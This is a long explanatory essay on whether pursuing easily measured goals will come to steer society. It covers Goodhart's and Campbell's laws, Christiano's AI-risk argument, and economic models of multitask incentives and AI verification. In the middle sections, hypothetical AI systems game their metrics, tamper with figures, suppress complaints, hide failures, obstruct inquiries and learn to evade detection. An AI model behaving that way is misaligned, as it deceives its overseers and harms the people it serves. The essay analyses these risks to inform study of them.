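# Measurable goals and the direction of society: will what is easy to define crowd out what matters?

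## The claim and the terms it uses

A factory owner can set a goal of making more widgets and count the results, but a town council has no comparable way to measure whether the town is becoming wiser. Most people would probably still prefer the wiser town to the extra widgets. A family of arguments in economics, philosophy and AI research starts from this difference in how easily goals can be measured. The arguments share the claim that as people get better tools for pursuing measurable goals, society will produce more and more of what is measured, at the expense of things people value for their own sake.

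Economists use "widget" to mean an unspecified manufactured product, and "factories and widgets" here stands for any countable output, including profit, test results and published papers. The image's use in this argument goes back to *The steering problem*, a 2014 essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano warned that if people can maximise only what they can precisely define, they may end up among machines that pursue only "bigger factories and better widgets".

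Christiano gives the example of an academic conference whose organisers hand the job to a very capable machine. They could try to write down what makes a conference good, but the list is long and they would probably never finish it. They could have the machine imitate successful organisers, but then it would never outperform them. Or they could tell it to maximise attendees' satisfaction, measured by a questionnaire. A short questionnaire would get them a conference designed around the questionnaire, and a thorough one would add a great deal to the cost.

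### Four properties of a goal

People who call a goal "measurable" often conflate four properties, though a goal can have some of them without the others. A goal is *definable* if someone can state exactly what would count as reaching it. It is *measurable* if some available number tracks progress toward it, so that a person or a machine can compare two attempts and keep the better one. It is *verifiable* if someone can reliably check afterward whether the work succeeded. It may or may not be *valuable in itself*.

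Each property can occur without the other three. Suppose someone wants the number of birds in flight over Europe at noon next Tuesday to be even. The goal is definite, but nobody can count the birds or check afterwards whether the number was even, and nobody has a reason to care. A wine critic's score out of a hundred gives winemakers a number to raise, but no one can say exactly what the score measures, no later event could show that a 91 should have been an 89, and the points have no value in themselves. Someone trying to recall a name on the tip of their tongue cannot define it and has no dependable score for near misses, but recognizes it at once when somebody says it. A friendship is valuable for its own sake, but two friends who tried to define theirs or grade it every month would have little success.

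Ordinary goals can have some of these properties without the others. A mathematician looking for a proof has a goal that is definable and verifiable, since a reader can check the finished proof line by line. But the mathematician has no measure of progress along the way, which is part of why proofs are hard to find. A doctor who wants a patient to be alive in thirty years has a goal that anyone can verify, but only by waiting thirty years, so in the meantime the doctor monitors blood pressure.

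It matters a good deal whether new tools favour whatever people can verify or only what supplies a running score. In the first case, they favour mathematics and much of science as well as widgets, and the picture of a world given over to factories looks exaggerated. In the second, they favour a much narrower range of things.

### Intrinsic and instrumental value

A thing has intrinsic value if it is valuable for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is valuable as a means to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates the difference by asking why it is good to help people in need. Helping them is good because it meets their needs, and meeting their needs is good perhaps because it pleases them. If we keep asking why each thing is good, we eventually reach something that is good in itself, and this has intrinsic value.

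Philosophers disagree about where the chain of means and ends stops. Hedonists stop at pleasure. Most others have a longer list, and one of the longest is William Frankena's, which includes life, health, knowledge, wisdom, beauty, love, friendship, freedom, adventure, power, achievement and a good reputation. Widgets and money are not on it. They matter for what they lead to, which may be a great deal if the widget is, for example, a hearing aid. But on the encyclopedia's account, a means adds no value beyond that of its end, so if someone found a shorter route to the same end, no value would be lost by skipping the means. A factory whose output no longer leads to anything on a list like Frankena's therefore contributes nothing, however much it makes, and this is the outcome the claim warns of.

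Some intrinsically valuable things can be measured, though. Life and health are on Frankena's list, and death rates track them fairly well. Things can also lack a measure without being valuable in themselves. Trust between business partners, for example, may matter mostly for the deals it makes possible. If the claim is right, the things at risk are *unmeasured goods*, meaning things people value that no available measure captures well.

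Some things that matter lack a measure because nobody has invented one yet. Some philosophers think that in certain cases there is no number to find. On one reading of Isaiah Berlin, liberty and equality are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better than the other and they are not equal either. G. E. Moore argued that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. He thought that a person's awareness of a beautiful object may be worth a lot even if the awareness and the object are each worth little alone. If so, somebody could score every component of a good life accurately and still get the wrong total by adding up the scores. Other philosophers reject Moore's principle and think that value does add up. The argument about society doesn't depend on who is right, because it requires only that nobody has the number now.

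### Measures, targets and proxies

A *measure* is a number or test that people use to judge how well they are meeting a goal. A *target* is a measure with rewards or penalties attached. A *proxy* is a measure that people pursue in place of the goal it stands for.

The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a medical test that shows a patient to be in good health. The result indicates health but does nothing to make the patient healthier. Exercise, by contrast, is a means to health, and more of it usually helps. Many proxies are more like the test than the exercise. Exam marks, for example, indicate learning, and a school that raises only the marks does little for its pupils, just as altering a patient's test results would not improve the patient's health.

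Braganza (2022), in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, argues that people use proxies because decisions require them to rank their options on a single scale. Universities rank researchers by publications, school systems use test scores, and markets rank firms by profit. These numbers are imperfect measures of the goals they stand for. A journal, for example, has to accept a paper before anyone knows whether other laboratories can repeat the result, and a test has room for only so many questions. Competition makes the measures worse because everyone in the ranking has a reason to work on the number itself. Braganza doubts that societies could give up proxies, and does not conclude that they should.

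### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the quantity of money in order to control inflation. The total depends on which bank deposits are counted, and each country chose the total whose past relationship with national income looked steadiest. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, partly because of the oil shock and a property boom and bust. But the economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, noticed that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the totals that the banks had chosen as targets. He tells the story in an encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018), where he also repeats the remark "We did not leave the monetary targets; rather they left us," which people attribute to Gerald Bouey, governor of the Bank of Canada.

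At a conference in Sydney in July 1975, Goodhart proposed a law: when the authorities try to control something by relying on a pattern in past statistics, the pattern tends to break down. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which held the conference, traces the first reference to the law to the paper *Problems of Monetary Management*. Goodhart never meant it very seriously. An entry on the law calls it a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The entry does offer a two-part explanation. People under a new system of control change their behaviour to meet the target. The authorities, who would like to announce a success, may also change their own behaviour, or ignore it when they see somebody manipulating the figures.

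The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, not Goodhart, wrote the version most people quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It appears in *‘Improving ratings’* (Strathern, 1997), which is about the auditing of British universities. One of its examples is the upper-second-class degree, which distinguishes less between students the more everybody expects them to get one. Both Goodhart's sentence and Strathern's are about information. Goodhart's says that a statistical relationship stops holding, and Strathern's that people can no longer learn from a number what they used to. Neither says that the goal itself suffers, and students who all get the same class of degree may have learned as much as ever.

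The American psychologist Donald Campbell did say that the goal suffers. Campbell worked on how to evaluate social programmes, and presented a version of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) at a conference in Hungary in May 1974, a year before Goodhart's remark. He wrote that the more a society relies on a number to make decisions, the more pressure people will be under to corrupt the number, and the more likely the number will be to "distort and corrupt" whatever it is meant to monitor. Campbell counted these as two laws, one about the indicator and one about the social processes.

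Police work provided an example of both. Some American authorities judged their police by the clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved. Officers could improve it by not recording a complaint until they had solved it, which made the number unreliable. The practice of judging police this way also damaged the work of the courts. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick found that a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries. In many cases, Skolnick believed, the burglar had not committed them.

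Campbell described this evidence as mostly anecdotal and offered the laws as true "at least for the U.S. scene". There were exceptions, such as the cost-of-living index, which seemed relatively immune to distortion even though governments used it regularly. Campbell wanted researchers to find out why. The law as he originally presented it therefore describes a pressure that some institutions apparently withstand.

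Later writers have collected many ideas related to the two laws. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, list several, including goal displacement, the cobra effect and the McNamara fallacy, and look for a single mechanism behind them. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, think that loose terminology has hidden several distinct kinds of failure. They study what happens when people *optimise* a measure, meaning that they search for the action that scores best on it, and continue until further optimisation is "ineffective or harmful". Ineffective optimisation wastes effort. *Proxy failure*, in the strict sense, is the harmful case, in which pushing the proxy further sets back the real goal.

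### Three claims of rising strength

The claim about society's direction is really a chain of three:

1. People, firms and machines pursue measurable goals more effectively than goals nobody can measure.
2. Those who pursue measurable goals therefore gain a growing share of resources and influence.
3. Measurable goals therefore set the long-run direction of society.

Each of these claims can be true while the next is false. Chess players pursue their ratings very effectively but own little of the world's wealth. A firm can grow rich by pursuing profit, and its founder can then spend the fortune on a library rather than on making more profit.

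Effectiveness leads to a growing share only if some process rewards the measure. Braganza describes one: a company that does well grows and other companies copy it, and a successful scientist trains students who carry on the same methods. This can happen without anyone being cynical. Braganza cites a model by Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath in which researchers never alter their methods in response to incentives. Rigour still declines under most plausible assumptions, because less rigorous methods produce more papers and the academic system selects for papers. Braganza's own simulation adds people who care about the shared goal for its own sake, and their caring holds back the drift towards practices that serve only the proxy. It is uncertain how far it would do so outside a simulation.

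Christiano expects the share to grow because supervision takes people's time. If a million people had to oversee a billion machines, waiting for human judgement would become a serious bottleneck. Operations that did without that judgement would probably outcompete the rest, unless people coordinated to prevent this and accepted some short-term losses.

The claim about society's direction requires the strongest assumptions. Voters, owners and parents can spend what the factories earn on schools, parks or time with their friends, and to a large extent they do. Measurable goals will set the direction of society only if this redirection fails and keeps failing for a long time. Someone could accept the first two claims entirely and still doubt that this will happen.

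Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes how all three claims could come true if developers fail to build AI systems that try to do what their operators want. A different worry is value capture, in which people come to replace their own rich values with a simple measure. Some people dispute both worries because they think markets and governments notice bad measures and correct them, and others because they think capable AI will be able to pursue goals nobody can define. These positions differ on when pursuing a partial measure destroys what it leaves out, what happened when governments and firms ran institutions by targets, whether AI is advancing fastest where people can check the results, and whether a society that took this course could turn back.

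## The argument that measurable goals will come to steer society

In the first half of *What failure looks like*, Christiano argues that people could lose control of society's direction without any single disaster. Modern AI methods work far better on measurable goals than on other goals, so the measurable ones would gradually take over. Six years before the essay, he had expected something close to the opposite. The essay appeared in March 2019 on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers post their work, and some of what he meant became clear only in the comments.

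### How the idea developed, 2013 to 2019

Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, argued against the common fear that competition will strip away empathy until only the ruthless have any influence. Whatever people want from the distant future, they have the same reason to survive and gather resources now. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people will compete for resources as hard as a rival who wants to fill it with copies of himself, and will spend them on happy people later. Competition among people who plan ahead therefore favours patience, whether they are kind or selfish. Patient investors earn higher returns, and people who care what government will look like in a hundred years spend their political influence on that instead of on this year's victories. Christiano also thought that people tend to want fairly generous things when they think about the far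 future, so he expected that future to be "much more altruistic than the present".

All this requires agents that can grow while keeping the values that made them want to grow. Organisations today are bad at this. Those that value expansion for its own sake expand aggressively, while others struggle to grow without compromising their values, and a foundation's purposes drift toward those of the staff it can hire. *Why might the future be good?* relies on future machines to remove these handicaps, because people could choose the machines' values directly. A reader asked whether anyone would manage to build machines with altruistic values in time. Christiano conceded that he hadn't dealt with how values might change during a transition to machine intelligence. He put the chance that people would handle it between 50 and 90 percent.

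Christiano (2014), in *Three impacts of machine intelligence*, predicted faster growth, lower wages and, more speculatively, a world in which human values are no longer the only thing shaping the future. Most processes that change the world, such as asteroid impacts and continental drift, have no aim, but people do. Since human wishes were almost the only force pushing steadily in one direction, Christiano expected that humanity, if it survived, would end up with roughly the world it wanted, though automation could change this.

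Christiano's example was PepsiCo. Today the company is a group of people who must by law serve other people's interests, so it would be surprising if it controlled 30 percent of the world's resources for a purpose no human cares about. An automated PepsiCo could keep pursuing profit and remain useful, with nobody inside it who wanted anything else. People also could not closely supervise many such companies once machines far outnumbered humans. He wrote that he would be sad to see our descendants maximising values we gave them "because they were easily specified and instrumentally useful at the time."

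In 2013 Christiano pictured machines faithfully pursuing somebody's values, and the open question was whose. By 2014 he thought machines might end up with the wrong values partly because those values were easier to define, but he mentioned this only in his closing sentence and didn't explain how it would happen. In 2019 he explained it by the way developers train AI. He had also become more pessimistic about remedies. In 2014 he thought regulation or other coordination was more likely to prevent this impact than to prevent the other two. In 2019 he expected any state that seriously slowed down to fall behind economically and militarily.

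### The steps of the argument

The 2019 argument begins with a campaigner who wants a voter, Bob, to vote for Alice. The campaigner can try several messages and keep the one that works, or model Bob's behavior and search for the message most likely to succeed. Both methods need a quick, countable result, such as a vote. A friend who wants to help Bob judge whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants has no such result to go by, so the friend has to understand both politics and Bob. Evidence still helps, but only someone who already understands the question can interpret it.

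In Christiano's other examples, raising the satisfaction people report is easier than helping them live good lives, reducing reported crimes is easier than preventing crime, and making someone feel less uncertain is easier than adding to what they know. An app that asks its users every evening how satisfied they are will have thousands of answers within a week, and its makers can test which messages raise reported satisfaction. Finding out whether the same users are living well might take forty years, and even then they might disagree about it. This difference existed before AI, and it supports the claim that people pursue measurable goals more effectively than unmeasurable ones.

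Machine learning carries out the same trial and error on a vast scale. Developers start with a program that has a huge number of adjustable settings, score what it does, change the settings slightly in whichever direction raises the score, and repeat. In a podcast interview with Filan (2021), Christiano pointed out that developers therefore have to turn every task into a signal of whether the program is doing well or badly. If they train an AI to run a warehouse, the training process ultimately receives a set of numbers about how the deliveries went. The finished system may understand warehouses very well and not use trial and error itself, but the developers still selected it for its numbers, and they can't make that selection without them.

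AI would widen the advantage that measurable goals already have. A campaign team might test three leaflets, while a learning system can test a million messages and adapt each one to its reader. The friend who is trying to help Bob think also gets some help from AI, and Christiano accepts that people may benefit enormously from automated reasoning. But he predicts that AI will help more with goals that can be measured than with goals that can't. This prediction strengthens the claim about effectiveness, and the case for treating AI as a turning point depends on it.

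The next step in the argument is that those who pursue measurable goals gain a growing share of resources and influence. Most firms, governments and people have some goals that are easy to measure and some that are not. Those that concentrate on the easily measured ones succeed more often, and so come to control more. Suppose two newspapers buy the same AI, one to gain subscribers and the other to keep its readers well informed. The first can test every headline overnight, while the second has no test for how well informed its readers are. Ten years later, the first may own the second. Christiano gives little support for this step in his essay, writing only that machine learning will amplify social pressures that "already favor easily-measured goals".

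The AI researcher Richard Ngo doubted that competition would push most institutions hard enough for this to happen. Christiano replied that he wasn't assuming any increase in competition. As winning subscribers becomes easier relative to informing readers, the two newspapers would shift toward winning subscribers even if they competed no harder than they do now.

The last step of the argument is about what sets society's direction. People now strongly influence the future by thinking and talking about what they want from it. Christiano expects their reasoning to weaken relative to the kind that trial and error produces, until "powerful optimization with easily-measurable goals" sets the direction instead. He doesn't expect people to get worse at reasoning about what they want.

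Owners could still try to redirect the proceeds. The investors in Christiano's essay own shares in increasingly profitable companies and use the profits to try to change the world, but their advisers get better at persuading them that they have had an effect, until eventually they have none. Christiano also described to Filan a rich person who keeps giving subordinates instructions, finds that nothing ever happens, and can't work out why or whom to hold responsible. Voting could fail in the same way, because legislators can win support with laws that only seem to solve problems. Most people would have only a vague sense that something was wrong, because they would be getting richer for a while, and well-informed people would disagree about whether things were going badly.

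This is the least supported step in the argument, and the claim that measurable goals will set society's long-run direction depends on it. The examples of investors and legislators illustrate how people might lose control. Christiano compares the early stages to corporate lobbying, but he gives no case in which a whole society lost control this way.

### Policing, from start to finish

Christiano covers policing in two sentences, but his general account of how people patch bad measures fills in the middle of the story.

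Suppose a city hands its police planning to an AI system and scores it on how many crimes people report and how safe they tell surveyors they feel. At first this works well, because the easiest way to reduce burglary reports is to reduce burglary. The system learns where burglars strike and sends patrols there, and crime itself falls. The council gives the department a bigger budget, and other cities with worse figures buy the same system. Measurable goals have proved easier to pursue and have attracted more resources, and so far everybody is better off.

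Cheap ways of preventing crime eventually run out, and the system keeps searching for ways to lower reported crime. Donald Hobson, commenting on the essay, suggested that it might, for example, find a longer crime report form. Fewer victims would finish the form, so reported crime would go down. People would soon notice. The council could then set a fixed length for the form and add a yearly survey asking residents whether they had been victims of crime, and the score would track crime again.

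Christiano expects patches like this to work for quite a long time, which is part of the danger. He explained why to Filan by describing an employee who cares only about good performance reviews. Such an employee can do a lot of useful work. If he fakes a week's figures and his boss finds out the week after, the boss can start judging him by the month, and that kind of faking stops working. The boss can keep lengthening the period, and this will fix every problem seen so far. The remaining problems all take longer to show up, or are more elaborate, than any the boss has seen. The city council would likewise move from weekly figures to yearly ones and then to a five-year audit. After each change it would have a better record, and so a better reason to hand over more of the work.

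Patching stops working once the police system is too complicated for human auditors to follow. The council then needs a second AI to audit the first, and it has to train that one on a score as well, perhaps councillors' satisfaction with its reports. Clean reports satisfy councillors, so the auditor can be rewarded for writing them even when the police system has problems. The measure still differs from the goal, but the difference is now in how the council judges its auditor, which residents are even less likely to notice.

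Reform also begins to meet resistance. An inquiry that uncovers hidden crime makes people feel less safe, which lowers the police system's score, so a system that has become good at protecting its score will also be good at obstructing inquiries. Christiano imagines millions of systems with simple goals like this one together opposing any large attempt to fix things. By then the figures are excellent, but the police keep complaints down by suppressing them, hide their own failures, and manipulate and coerce the people they serve. The example supports the claim about society's direction only at this stage, because until now the residents could still change what the police were doing.

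Hobson was more optimistic about his own example. He thought people would catch the system many times before it found a trick nobody noticed, and that each scandal would make them slower to trust the next system. He expected the result to be no less aligned with what people want than modern capitalism is. This is a good reason to expect the early failures to be small. But Hobson was assuming AI only a little better than that of 2019, and AI has since passed that limit. Catching a system also doesn't always teach it what its developers hope, as Christiano explained to Filan using the warehouse example again. If the AI tampers with the delivery figures, its developers can mark this as bad behaviour in the training data. The AI may then learn to concentrate on deliveries, or it may learn to stop the developers from recording its tampering next time, since both lessons fit the data equally well.

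### What Christiano assumes

An AI that learned to concentrate on deliveries would have *intent alignment*, which Christiano defined to Filan as an AI trying to do what people want it to do. A police system with intent alignment would take into account that the council didn't want victims to give up halfway through a form. The 2019 argument assumes that developers fail to achieve intent alignment, and Christiano had to repeat this condition in the comments.

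He repeated it to Wei Dai, among others. Dai, another writer on AI risk, had listed several dangers that the essay seemed to leave out, including AI propaganda so powerful that it drives everybody more or less insane. Christiano classed this as a separate problem. Dai found that odd, because mass persuasion looks like an extreme case of getting what you can measure. Dai seems right. An AI that faithfully does what a campaign manager wants may still flood a country with persuasion, because the manager wants votes. If so, solving intent alignment would remove the failures in which machines deceive their operators, but not those in which the operators themselves are pursuing a measurable goal.

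Christiano also did not think failure was the likely outcome. When the researcher Carl Shulman asked him how the story ends, he answered that in his median outcome people solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. In 2021 he told Filan that the danger of misaligned AI made the future perhaps 10 or 20 percent worse in expectation, a figure that already allows for the chance that developers succeed. Zack Davis, reviewing the essay on LessWrong, called its first half a "dark mirror" of the 2013 essay, since both are about how humane the economy will remain as it takes off, and the answer has gone from "Mostly" to "Not". That overstates the change, because in both years Christiano thought that things would probably turn out all right, and in 2019 he was describing the case in which they don't.

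He thought that in the most likely kind of failure, people would have solved enough of the problem to stop AI systems from killing anyone or tampering with cameras. Video of the world would still look fine, but the trouble would lie in facts too complicated for people to understand.

Shulman doubted that such a halfway state could last. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo things like Facebook's pursuit of clicks. In his view, people who had lost the power to undo such things would soon lose control of nearly everything. Christiano agreed that the period might be short, and thought that machines might openly take over within about a year of things going wrong. He also thought he had misled readers by ending the first half of the essay with humanity spreading through the stars, because he had meant to describe the last period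 when people could still have changed the outcome.

### Whether the problem is new

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and public policy, asked whether Christiano was describing a future catastrophe or just current events. Mowshowitz thought that the problem had been quite bad before machine learning and that machine learning had already made it much worse. He thought our civilisation had little ability left to get anything that people can't measure in a short feedback loop. Even on LessWrong, he wrote, it was nearly impossible to win anyone over by appealing to a concern that nobody could measure. He asked what someone who believed this should do. The one direct reply to that question suggested getting a job at a company that controls an important algorithm.

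Mowshowitz was reporting an impression and gave no evidence for it. If he is right, measurable goals had an advantage and were gaining influence long before anyone trained an AI on them, so that part of the argument doesn't depend on any special facts about machine learning. But the rest of Christiano's argument becomes harder to accept, because he considers human deliberation a powerful force today, and on Mowshowitz's account it has already lost much of its power.

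The researcher Tobias Baumann accepted that organisations have always worked toward what they can easily measure, but asked why AI should make this problem worse. Machine learning in 2019 might be poor at goals that are hard to represent in a computer, but Baumann saw this as a weakness of the methods of the day. He thought a system with general intelligence should be able to pursue hard-to-measure goals too. In that case, it would be hard to predict whether the old problem would get better or worse.

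Christiano answered that machine learning largely consists of techniques that "try a bunch of things and do more of what works". He agreed that AI in general need not be best at easily measured goals, and said he was describing what he thought was most likely to go wrong in practice. He added that getting past the difficulty would in some real sense require solving alignment. These concessions limit the argument to AI that people build by scoring its results, and only for as long as skill at scored tasks doesn't carry over to other tasks.

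Another commenter, John Maxwell, asked why developers couldn't apply the same trial and error to the measures themselves, trying many and keeping whichever generalised best. Christiano didn't reply. This might work reasonably well in policing, because a city can check its crime reports against hospital admissions and insurance claims. It would be harder with measures of a good life, since somebody would first have to know which measures correctly identified the people who were living well.

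## Why effort and automation follow what can be measured

Christiano gives examples of measurable goals being easier to pursue than others, but no formal model of why this happens or how far it goes. Two economic models help explain this. A 1991 model describes how a worker divides effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one. A 2026 model describes which tasks firms automate and which results people have the resources to check. Each model supports part of the claim about society's direction, but each also has results that count against it.

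### A worker with two tasks

Economists study how an employer should pay an employee whose effort is partly hidden. They call this the principal-agent problem, with the employer as principal and the employee as agent. Early models usually gave the employee one task. In these models, paying by results made the employee work harder, and the main drawback was that the employee bore some risk, because results depend partly on luck. By this reasoning, pay by results should be very common, but a great many employment contracts specify a fixed wage.

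Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explained the puzzle by modelling an employee with more than one task. A bonus then affects how the employee divides effort among the tasks as well as how hard they work. Their example was the American dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect pupils' curiosity, creative thinking, writing and speaking, because the tests covered only basic skills. In the model, the bonus can have both effects on the same teacher.

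The central version of the model assumes that an hour on one task is exactly as tiring as an hour on another, so the employee cares only about the total. It also assumes that the employee likes working up to a certain number of hours, needs no reward for them, and will divide them however the employer prefers. The employer knows what each division of time would be worth, but can base pay only on the measured task. Pay is a fixed sum plus an amount proportional to the measure.

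If the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best bonus for the measured task is zero. This is true even if the measure is perfectly accurate and the employee doesn't mind risk.

### A teacher with a bonus

Suppose a teacher spends t hours a week on a class, and the burden of this work to the teacher is (t − 10)²/2. The burden is lowest at ten hours, so on a fixed salary the teacher works ten hours. At the school's request, the teacher spends five of them preparing pupils for a test and five on discussion and essays. The school can infer the hours of test preparation from the scores, and it then offers a bonus of 2 for each of those hours.

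The cost of working a little longer is t − 10 per hour. This reaches 2 at twelve hours, so the teacher now works twelve hours. The teacher spends all twelve on test preparation, because an hour of discussion is just as tiring and earns nothing.

The teacher now works more, but whether the pupils gain depends on how the two kinds of teaching combine. If pupils need both, the value to them might be the square root of the product of the two efforts, which falls from √(5 × 5) = 5 to √(12 × 0) = 0. If an hour of either kind does pupils as much good as an hour of the other, the value is the sum, which rises from 10 to 12. Even then the bonus is too large, because the two extra hours cost the teacher 2, as much as the pupils gain. A bonus of 1 would have produced eleven hours, a gain of 1 for the pupils at a cost of 0.5 to the teacher.

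A smaller bonus is hardly any better for pupils who need both kinds of teaching. With a bonus of one hundredth, the teacher would work 10.01 hours, all on test preparation. Real teachers are presumably less easily moved. The teacher here switches entirely to test preparation because we assumed that the two tasks are equally tiring and draw on the same energy.

Suppose instead that test preparation and discussion tire the teacher separately, so that the total strain is (p − 5)²/2 + (d − 5)²/2 for p hours of test preparation and d hours of discussion. The bonus of 2 now raises test preparation to seven hours and leaves discussion at five. Pupils who need both are better off, because their benefit, √(p × d), rises from 5 to about 5.9. The bonus therefore does serious harm only if the tasks compete for the teacher's effort and pupils can't substitute one for the other.

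Holmstrom and Milgrom also have a formula for less extreme cases, in which the employee does some of each task. In simplified notation it is:

best bonus = (M − k × U) / (1 + R)

M is the value to the employer of a little more measured work, and U is the value of a little more unmeasured work. The number k is how many hours of unmeasured work the employee drops for each extra hour of measured work. R is larger when the measure is less accurate or the employee dislikes risk more. Suppose M is 2, U is 3 and there is no risk. If the tasks don't compete, k is 0 and the best bonus is 2. If every hour of test preparation displaces an hour of discussion, k is 1 and the best bonus is −1, so the school should pay teachers less when scores go up. But teachers could lower scores on purpose, so a sensible school would pay no bonus. If preparing for the test makes discussion easier, k is negative and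 the bonus should be higher than 2.

### Why employers hold back

The 1991 model, often cited as a warning about bonuses, describes an employer who avoids the problem. The employer knows that the unmeasured task matters and foresees that a bonus would draw effort away from it, so they keep the bonus small or don't offer one.

Home remodelling contracts rarely reward finishing on time, although delays are common and can be very disruptive, while commercial builders' contracts often do. Holmstrom and Milgrom think this is because commercial buyers can specify and check the quality of the work, so they can reward speed without getting a badly built office. They concede that other explanations are possible, such as homeowners changing their minds about the design.

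Fast-food chains are a more striking case. At the time, firms such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30 percent of their restaurants and franchised the rest. A franchisee kept at least 90 percent of sales revenue after royalties, while the manager of an otherwise similar company-owned restaurant typically got no explicit reward for sales or profit. Franchisees also have a stake in the long-run value of their restaurants, which gives them a reason to look after things that don't show up in this month's sales. A salaried manager with a large sales bonus would lack that reason. This evidence comes from other researchers, and it fits the model but doesn't rule out other explanations.

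An employer can also forbid distractions instead of rewarding work. The model predicts more rules where performance is harder to measure, so the rigidity of bureaucracies may be less foolish than people usually think. Or the employer can split the job. If one teacher does only test preparation and another only discussion, a bonus for the first doesn't reduce the time spent on discussion. At a bonus of 2, they would work twelve and ten hours, worth √120, or about 11, to pupils who need both. Without bonuses, they would work ten hours each, worth 10. A bonus about a quarter as large would be better once the first teacher's extra effort is counted against the gain, but the larger bonus would no longer leave pupils worse off.

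Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a similar result for two identical workers sharing many small tasks. The employer should give one worker all the tasks that are easiest to measure, tie that worker's pay more closely to results, and expect more effort from them. So even a well-run firm puts extra effort into measurable work. This supports a harmless version of the claim that people pursue measurable goals more effectively. But the proof depends on the tasks being separable, and often they aren't. For example, a firm can't assign one machinist to make parts and another to make sure the first works carefully.

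The employer in this model cares about the unmeasured task and knows when it is being neglected. For the model to explain a society that neglects what matters, whoever sets the rewards would have to lack that concern or that knowledge. The model also assumes that a bonus doesn't change how much the teacher likes the job, so a school could withdraw the bonus and get its original ten hours back.

### The cost of doing work and the cost of checking it

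Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, start from costs. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work, and their working paper models the economy's transition toward it. They compare what it costs to have a machine do a task with what it costs to have a person check the result. In simplified notation, the first cost is:

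cost to automate = H / (K × (A + P))

H stands for how much information the task involves, or roughly how many things someone would have to measure in order to do it well. K is computing power, A is public knowledge and P is the private data that firms hold. Doubling computing power halves the cost of automating every task. The second cost is:

cost to verify = w × t / S

Here w is the wage of an expert checker, S is the checker's experience, and t is how long it takes to learn whether the result is good. An error that stops a program from running shows up in milliseconds, while an investment in a new company may take years to succeed or fail. Catalini and colleagues multiply the wage by the whole wait, even if reading the work takes an afternoon, because whoever approves it remains responsible until the outcome is known. Experience lowers the cost by letting an expert foresee the outcome.

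If the wage is 100, the wait is 10 and experience is 5, checking costs 200. Doubling computing power doesn't change this cost, but halving the checker's experience doubles it to 400. Hiring a better expert may not reduce the cost if wages rise faster than experience.

Catalini and colleagues expect experience to shrink because machines take over the junior work through which people acquire it, a problem they call the "Missing Junior Loop". In their simplified model, the stock of experience settles at the hours people spend on such work and on practice, divided by the rate at which skills fade. If the hours halve, experience eventually halves too. They cite research that found a 16 percent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. This is consistent with their prediction, but it doesn't yet show a shortage of people experienced enough to check machines'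 work. The experts who remain face the "Codifier's Curse", in which each correction they make to a machine's work becomes training data for the machine that replaces them.

### The measurability gap and the four regimes

A firm automates a task if the machine costs less than the going wage. It can afford to check the result if checking costs less than its *verification budget*, the most it is willing to spend on checking. The *measurability gap* is the share of all tasks that firms automate minus the share whose results they can afford to check.

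Imagine an economy with 100 tasks, of which machines can do 70 cheaply and people can afford to check 50. The gap is 20 percentage points. If 40 tasks pass both tests, the four regimes look like this:

| | People can afford to check it | People can't afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone: 40 tasks | Runaway Risk Zone: 30 tasks |
| Costly to automate | Human Artisan Zone: 10 tasks | Pure Tacit Zone: 20 tasks |

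There are 30 risky tasks, not 20, because machines can't cheaply do 10 of the tasks that people can check. The gap can even be negative while risky tasks exist. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the Runaway Risk Zone is what matters. They keep the gap as a gauge because it equals the number of risky tasks once machines can do everything.

Mathematical proofs and predictions of protein structure belong in the safe zone, since checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. It takes a long time to learn whether a company strategy was right, and a machine can write a persuasive one for almost nothing. Firms use machines for such tasks anyway, because they keep the savings while much of the risk falls on other people or arrives years later. If nobody holds firms liable, they cut what they spend on verification toward the minimum. In *Execution is becoming cheap, trust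 is not*, a presentation for a town hall on the future of work, Wu (2026) described unchecked work as hidden debt.

The formulas are less clear about which jobs machines will take first. The wait for results appears only in the cost of verification, so slow feedback makes a task harder to check but no harder to automate. Yet Catalini and colleagues advise workers to move into jobs with slow feedback, such as early-stage investing, because these are harder to automate. Elsewhere they list venture capital among the fields where machines can most easily fake success by pursuing short-term proxies. The formulas support this warning better than they support the career advice. Christiano expects machines to favour measurable goals because training requires quick scores, but the model includes this reason only loosely, through the information a task involves.

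### How unverified work can look like growth

National accounts record what people pay for things. If a firm buys software that passes every test but contains a hidden security flaw, the purchase adds to measured output. Paying someone to repair the flaw once it is found adds to output again. Similarly, sales of an AI tutor that keeps pupils satisfied by giving them the answers may rise while its pupils learn less.

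Catalini and colleagues call the apparent benefit "counterfeit utility". To measure the resources it wastes, they multiply the amount of machine work by the fraction that people don't verify and by how far the machines have drifted from what people intended. With 1,000 units of machine work, 40 percent unverified and a drift of 0.1, the waste is 40 units. If 90 percent is unverified and the drift is 0.5, the waste is 450 units.

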